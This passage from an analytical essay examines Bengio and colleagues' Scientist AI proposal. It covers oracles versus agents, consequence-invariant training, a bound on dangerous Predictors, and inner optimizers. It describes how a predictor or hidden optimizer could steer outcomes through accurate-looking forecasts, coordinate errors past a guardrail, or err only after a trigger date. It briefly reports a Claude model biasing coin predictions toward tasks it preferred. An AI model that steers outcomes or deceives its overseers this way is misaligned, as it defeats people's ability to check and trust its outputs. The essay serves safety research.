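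The second safeguard works for the agent in the server example, because a theory in which that agent lies about backups also predicts lost data. It fails for Christiano's beings. Their theory can give "this action does harm" whatever truth value suits them, because the harm would occur in our world, which the theory doesn't describe. Detection is also difficult, because under such a theory the statements that explain the data may be part of the deception. An exact posterior would give the correct weight of any particular program, but someone would first have to know which program to ask about and recognise that it contains schemers.

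Bengio and colleagues also argue that theories able to support a complicated harmful plan should be rare, because most causal mechanisms lack the necessary coordination. Christiano's case shows a gap in this argument. A short program may be able to produce beings who coordinate without anyone writing the coordination into it, just as a page of rules can produce very skilful games of Go. The group's formal safety result doesn't fill this gap, because it concerns Predictors that depart from the posterior and uses the posterior's own probabilities to measure how dangerous they are. Bengio and colleagues list the adequacy of the posterior as a separate assumption.

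Beings in other universes are a remote worry for any network that LawZero could train soon, but AI systems could cause a similar problem much sooner. They now write a growing share of the text that future predictors will learn from, and some may choose what to publish in order to influence those predictors. In that case the hostile theory may be true, and an honest predictor that gave it the right weight would trust the text less and expect trouble from its authors. The danger is that the predictor gives the theory too little weight because it lacks evidence.

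### Who acts when people follow the answers

Nobody in the dispute denies premise 4. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, count simulators as a kind of oracle and note that an oracle's answers can still manipulate the world. The disagreement is about whether acting on the answers turns the predictor into an agent.

In the LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the commenter who brought up the network that grades chess moves thought people could build an agent by accident even if nothing feeds the results back to the oracle. Others went further and suggested that a system is an agent if people act on its advice at all.

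A commenter who defended the idea of a non-agentic oracle rejected this last claim, arguing that an agent's outputs, unlike an oracle's, depend on how people plan to respond to them. In the chess example, suppose a player who wants to lose decides to play the lowest-rated move every turn. The classifier's ratings would stay the same, but an agent that knew about this plan and wanted the player to win would give the best move the lowest rating.

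The defender set aside predictions that affect their own truth. To cover them, the test should be whether the output adjusts to preserve its accuracy or to preserve some outcome. Suppose a jam on a bridge has a probability of 80% if nobody forecasts one, and enough drivers stay away after hearing a forecast of $q$ to reduce this to $0.8 - 0.6q$. The only accurate forecast is then 50%. If drivers ignored forecasts, it would be 80%, so an honest predictor's output depends on how people respond, but it changes to remain accurate. An agent that wanted the bridge clear would announce 100%, bringing the real probability down to 20%, and would accept being wrong.

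In *All of Ishual's Comments + Replies*, Ishual raised a harder case. People will want to use an oracle in obvious ways, such as asking it what code to put into a robot and then installing that code. Could an oracle trained only for truth push the world towards some outcome when people use it this directly?

A modelled agent could act through the Predictor's answers, and it would need no hidden aim to do so. The Predictor doesn't write code, so a scaffold would have to generate many programs and query the Predictor for the probability that each would make the robot do its job. The person who wrote the question supplies the goal, and the scaffold selects the highest-rated program. The combined system is an agent, although the Predictor would have given each program the same rating if nobody had planned to install it.

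Selecting programs by their ratings is also dangerous because the search can find the Predictor's worst mistakes, even if no schemer planted them. If the scaffold tries a million programs, of which one works safely, and the Predictor wrongly gives the top rating to one in 100,000 of the others, about ten bad programs will share that rating with the good one. The robot will then probably run a bad one. An ideal posterior would allow for such rare flaws in its ratings, but an approximation may not.

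The defender saw two ways to get more agency out of an oracle. One was to connect it to the world in a loop, so that it receives the results of each step and chooses the next. The defender thought this could in principle easily be as dangerous as training an agent by reinforcement over long periods. The other was to have it write a plan for people to carry out, which seemed much less worrying to the defender. Another participant thought this plausible but not certain. One reason to agree is that people can read a plan before they follow it, though this helps less if they cannot understand it.

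Bengio now intends to build such agents deliberately. In an interview reported in Wiblin (2026), *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, he proposed asking the honest predictor "agentic questions", such as how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal while also meeting a safety goal. Choosing actions based on the answers gives a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Bengio expects that modified training can give an agent that follows this policy the same kind of safety guarantees as the predictor.

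The goal of such an agent would be written in the question, where people can read it. According to Wiblin's summary, the same model would serve as both agent and guardrail, so neither would have a reason to outwit the other. But using the same model would also give them the same blind spots. If the Predictor wrongly rated a harmful action as effective and safe, the agent would choose it and the guardrail would let it through.

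## Does training give the predictor aims of its own?

A predictor could also develop aims of its own and slant its answers to serve them, even when nobody asks about a schemer. How likely this is depends mostly on how people train it.

In the LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper, one of its co-authors placed training methods on a spectrum by how likely they are to produce a dangerous agent. In this view, the risk is higher if a method rewards outcomes in the world, measures them over long periods and gives the system rapid feedback. The risk also depends on how much of the world lies between the system and the outcome.

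The top of the spectrum is a system that takes many actions every second for years and is rewarded according to a company's share price. If it becomes competent, it is almost certainly a powerful agent, because training reinforced whatever raised the price. Reinforcement learning for current language models is much lower on the spectrum, since their tasks are shorter and less entangled with the outside world. Systems at the bottom, including Scientist AI, are trained on scores for the output itself, regardless of its effects. The co-author allowed that a network at the bottom could still learn to copy the outputs of one at the top, or that an agent could arise by accident, since nobody understands networks well enough to rule that out.

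Some evidence suggests that learning to act conflicts with learning to predict. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the language models Llama 2 and OLMo before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The tuned models predicted text worse than the originals, even text from conversations with chat assistants, and further training on the same kinds of text did not close the gap. When continuing their own writing, however, the tuned models gave the most likely next word piece an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the originals. Li and colleagues suggest that a system pursuing a goal has to keep its own future behaviour predictable, while a good predictor of other people's text has to reflect the real uncertainty about what comes next.

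Bengio's group cites this work in support of separating prediction from action. It suggests that behaving like an assistant doesn't improve a model's general accuracy. But it measures how training a model to act affects its predictions, so it doesn't address the point in dispute, which is how a system's aims are affected by training it to predict.

### Jumping the gap

The critic who raised the chess-grading example accepted the spectrum but still expected agents to emerge more easily than the co-author did. One of the critic's worries was that knowledge about agents could "jump the gap" to the model's own behavior. A model that has learned to predict deceptive agents might draw an analogy with itself and start to deceive.

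The critic also pointed to decision transformers. These networks learn from recordings to predict which action an agent took, given how much reward it later collected. If a user specifies a high reward, the network outputs actions likely to earn it. The network has clearly learned how to pursue a goal through prediction, but the goal comes from the user's request. The example therefore shows how easily people can use such knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a model would adopt a goal unprompted.

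Another participant asked what happens if the safer method is less efficient. For a fixed amount of computing power, training at the bottom of the spectrum probably produces less agency. However, developers who must reach a certain level of ability to compete may need more computing power to do so with the safer method. Nobody has measured the quantities involved, but suppose the safer method produces a tenth as much agency per unit of computing power and needs twenty times as much computing power. If agency grows in proportion to computing power, the resulting system is twice as agentic.

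*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* suggests that the Predictor would be at a disadvantage because observation alone often cannot distinguish a cause from a correlation, whereas an agent can intervene and see what changes. Bengio disagreed in an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours. He said that the Predictor could learn from records of what other agents did and what followed, and that he did not expect training to cost much more than it does for current models.

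### Training that ignores consequences

Researchers have long worried that even an AI built only to predict would want to change the world. Bengio said in the interview that they were assuming the AI is trained to make good predictions for as long as it runs. Such a system could improve its later predictions by lying now to get more computing power, or by making the world simpler, for example by getting people to kill each other.

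Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove that incentive. It forbids favouring a Predictor because of what its answers cause or might cause, whether in the score that training tries to improve, the way training updates the network, or the choice of which saved version to keep. Engineers could not, for example, release two versions for a month and keep the one whose forecasts came true more often, because that version might have done better by making self-fulfilling forecasts.

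The rule still permits predictions about consequences. The Predictor can learn to answer "If the system released this answer, would people be harmed?" because training penalises it only for departing from what the fixed data imply, not for the harm itself. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the training score into two parts. One part adjusts beliefs about the past and about what causes what until they explain the data. The other uses those beliefs to predict consequences, and the program stops it from changing them, so the Predictor can't revise its beliefs about the past to reach a more convenient prediction.

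The rule still allows a slower feedback loop, in which developers record what happens after a model's release and add it to the data for the next training run. If they also abandon designs whose first models disappointed users, they are selecting for consequences from one generation to the next, even though each run obeys the rule.

### A number that follows its forecast

The absence of an explicit reward may not be enough, so Bengio and colleagues add a formal condition. Consider any way of swapping possible futures, written $\sigma$, that leaves the past unchanged and makes no difference to the prior's probabilities. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it always satisfies

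$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x),$$

so that swapping the futures in both the statement and its context leaves the answer unchanged. If the prior treats the two sides of tomorrow's coin alike, for instance, a predictor that gives heads 60% and tails 40% fails. The Claude model that favoured coin results leading to tasks it preferred would fail as well. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior passes.

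The main example, a random walk, shows why accuracy alone does not prevent steering. A number starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of a step up equals the chance the predictor announced, but is never below 1/4 or above 3/4. Any announced chance within that range is therefore accurate.

Now suppose a predictor announces 3/4 whenever the number is below 10, 1/4 whenever it is above 10, and 1/2 at 10. Each announcement is exactly right. Below 10, the number rises by an average of half a step at a time, so it takes 20 steps on average to get from 0 to 10. It then spends about 78% of its time within one step of 10. A predictor that always announced 1/2 would be equally accurate, but the average time to reach 10 would be infinite. Comparing forecasts with results would reveal no fault in either predictor.

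The formal condition does tell them apart. Swapping up with down turns each position $z$ into $-z$ and changes nothing in the prior. Let $b(z)$ be the announced chance of a step up minus 1/2, which measures how hard the predictor pushes upwards. The condition requires

$$b(-z) = -b(z), \qquad b(0) = 0.$$

The predictor that steers to 10 pushes up by 1/4 at both 5 and −5, so it fails. It also fails at 0, where it should not push.

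However, a predictor that steers towards 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image. So does one that pulls towards 10 from any positive position and towards −10 from any negative one, because from 0 it is equally likely to reach 10 or −10 first. The protection is complete only when there are enough symmetries. Bengio and colleagues give the example of positions on a ring with a random starting point. All positions are then interchangeable, so a consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer towards any of them.

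They call the dependence on symmetries a critical caveat but do not analyse it. The dependence matters because the outcomes people fear rarely have a symmetric counterpart. For example, it is hard to think of a swap that turns "people can still switch the AI off" into an equally likely opposite while keeping the rest of the world consistent. The condition may therefore be of little use for assessing such outcomes.

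The random walk gives the full design another defence. If the scaffold queries the Predictor about the result of announcing 3/4, the only correct answer is 3/4, and the same holds for every other number in the range. The scaffold chooses the number, so any steering towards 10 would be in code that people can read. This defence requires accurate answers, but a partly trained Predictor will make errors. Bengio and colleagues do not expect a partly trained Predictor to satisfy the formal condition either. They require only that the training process treat equivalent futures alike.

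### A limit on dangerous Predictors

With enough training, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and it would then be safe if the posterior is safe enough behind the guardrail. It is harder to tell whether the Predictor is safe before then. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argued that agentic predictors are an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors, and the 2026 paper develops this idea into a theorem.

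The theorem concerns a harm that the designers specify. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set limit, compared with releasing nothing. Bengio and colleagues sort Predictors into bands with roughly the same loss, the error score that training reduces. They then define two quantities:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, among networks with random initial settings and no training.
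- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

At every step of training, the theorem states,

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If at most one random network in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that proportion by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

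The proof is short. Write $B$ for a band. The overall chance of danger is the chance within each band, weighted by how likely training is to end up there:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) = \sum_B P(\text{dangerous} \mid B)\,P(B) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}} \sum_B P(B)$$

The last sum equals 1, which gives the result. The inequality holds because the theorem assumes that training multiplies the dangerous fraction by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. The proof does not show that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should be, since consequence-invariant training has no signal favouring dangerous Predictors, but they cannot compute either quantity in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Bengio said in the interview that adding noise to training helps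 to secure the guarantee, but the paper leaves the effect of noise on $C_{\text{bad}}$ to future study.

He also described the guarantee as protection against anything a randomly initialised network could not do, and asked what evil could come from such a network. This overstates the theorem, which compares the trained network with random networks that have the same loss. A random network that predicted the world as well as a fully trained Predictor would be extremely capable. Even if $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1, training would be only as safe as drawing networks at random until one had a low loss. A participant in the 2025 discussion had given that procedure as an example of something people would not consider safer than ordinary training.

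Critics do not seem to have published a detailed rebuttal of the theorem, and the LessWrong objections to the 2025 paper were written before the theorem appeared. *AI Safety* (2026) adopts Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety system and adds independent verification and operational controls around it.

### Ten thousand errors with one cause

Bengio and colleagues illustrate why $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be small with a Predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that severely harming 100 users takes 100 harmful messages to each of them, and that the Predictor must wrongly pass every one as safe. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

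$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

The paper warns that the calculation assumes the errors are independent, which the theorem does not. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the actual fraction of Predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, however those errors arise.

The simulators objection gives a reason to doubt that the errors are independent, because a goal-directed process inside the network would produce many errors together. The paper's illustration can be tested with an example the paper does not include. Suppose one Predictor in a million in the band contains a process that underrates harm whenever this helps the chatbot's plan. Then at least one Predictor in a million is dangerous, whether the plan takes 100 messages or 10,000. The risk now depends mainly on how rare such processes are, not on how many errors the plan requires.

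A more careful calculation in the paper's appendix has the same weakness. It assumes that a Predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with roughly one dimension for each possible query. Suppose there are a million dimensions, of which 10,000 matter for some harm. On average, those 10,000 account for 1% of the total squared error. If danger requires them to account for 2%, the appendix's formula puts the chance of danger below $10^{-849}$. Now suppose that answers shift together in groups of 10,000, because each group depends on one process in the network. There are then only 100 independent dimensions, one of which matters. The average is still 1% and the danger threshold is still 2%, but the same formula now only puts the chance below 82%.

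Bengio and colleagues recognise that their estimate can collapse if harmful errors line up with directions in which Predictors can vary widely with little increase in loss. They also acknowledge that training could accidentally favour dangerous Predictors through ordinary features such as capability. Predicting skilled agents sometimes requires planning computations, and training for accuracy will favour networks that contain them. If what a network knows about agents can affect its own behaviour, some of those computations might come to influence its answers. Consequence-invariant training doesn't reward this, which is an advantage over reinforcement learning, but the size of the remaining risk is unknown.

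### Inner optimizers and unspoken knowledge

The Predictor might contain an inner optimizer, a goal-pursuing process that arises in the network without anyone designing it. The paper replies that the origin of such a process does not matter. To cause serious harm, it must make the Predictor depart from the posterior on many safety questions in a coordinated way. Training penalises those departures, and Bengio and colleagues expect the coordinated pattern to be rare among Predictors with similar loss.

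They add that the process could not easily stay hidden in the Predictor's reasoning. The Explainer has to put into words the statements it relies on, and an explanation that sounds plausible but does not support its conclusion should make the Predictor's probabilities inconsistent, which raises the loss. The process must therefore either appear in the explanations or keep producing wrong answers that training can penalise.

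The strength of that penalty depends on how often the relevant questions appear in training. If 10,000 fatal errors are spread among a billion equally weighted training queries, they affect one query in 100,000. Even large errors there would barely change the average loss, so training could easily leave them in a network that still makes many ordinary errors. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give safety questions a substantial share of the weight. This helps if the training questions resemble the ones that matter later, but it helps less if the Predictor errs only in rare circumstances, such as after a certain date. The Predictor needs no memory to do this, because the question may include the date.

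Some knowledge may also be missing from the explanations. Researchers call the problem of extracting such knowledge from a model "eliciting latent knowledge". The Predictor's separate form for questions of fact helps with knowledge that can be put into words. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network could still contain beliefs that no statement expresses. Bengio replied in the interview that questions in natural language would still get honest answers.

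A network can fail to report something it has learned without having any aim. It might detect a pattern typical of sabotage but not connect it to the statement "data will be lost", and so give a risk estimate that is too low. That error would be dangerous, but nothing would have selected it for its effects. An inner optimizer, by contrast, would use the same unreported knowledge to decide when a low estimate served its goal. An observer could not tell the two cases apart from a single low estimate.
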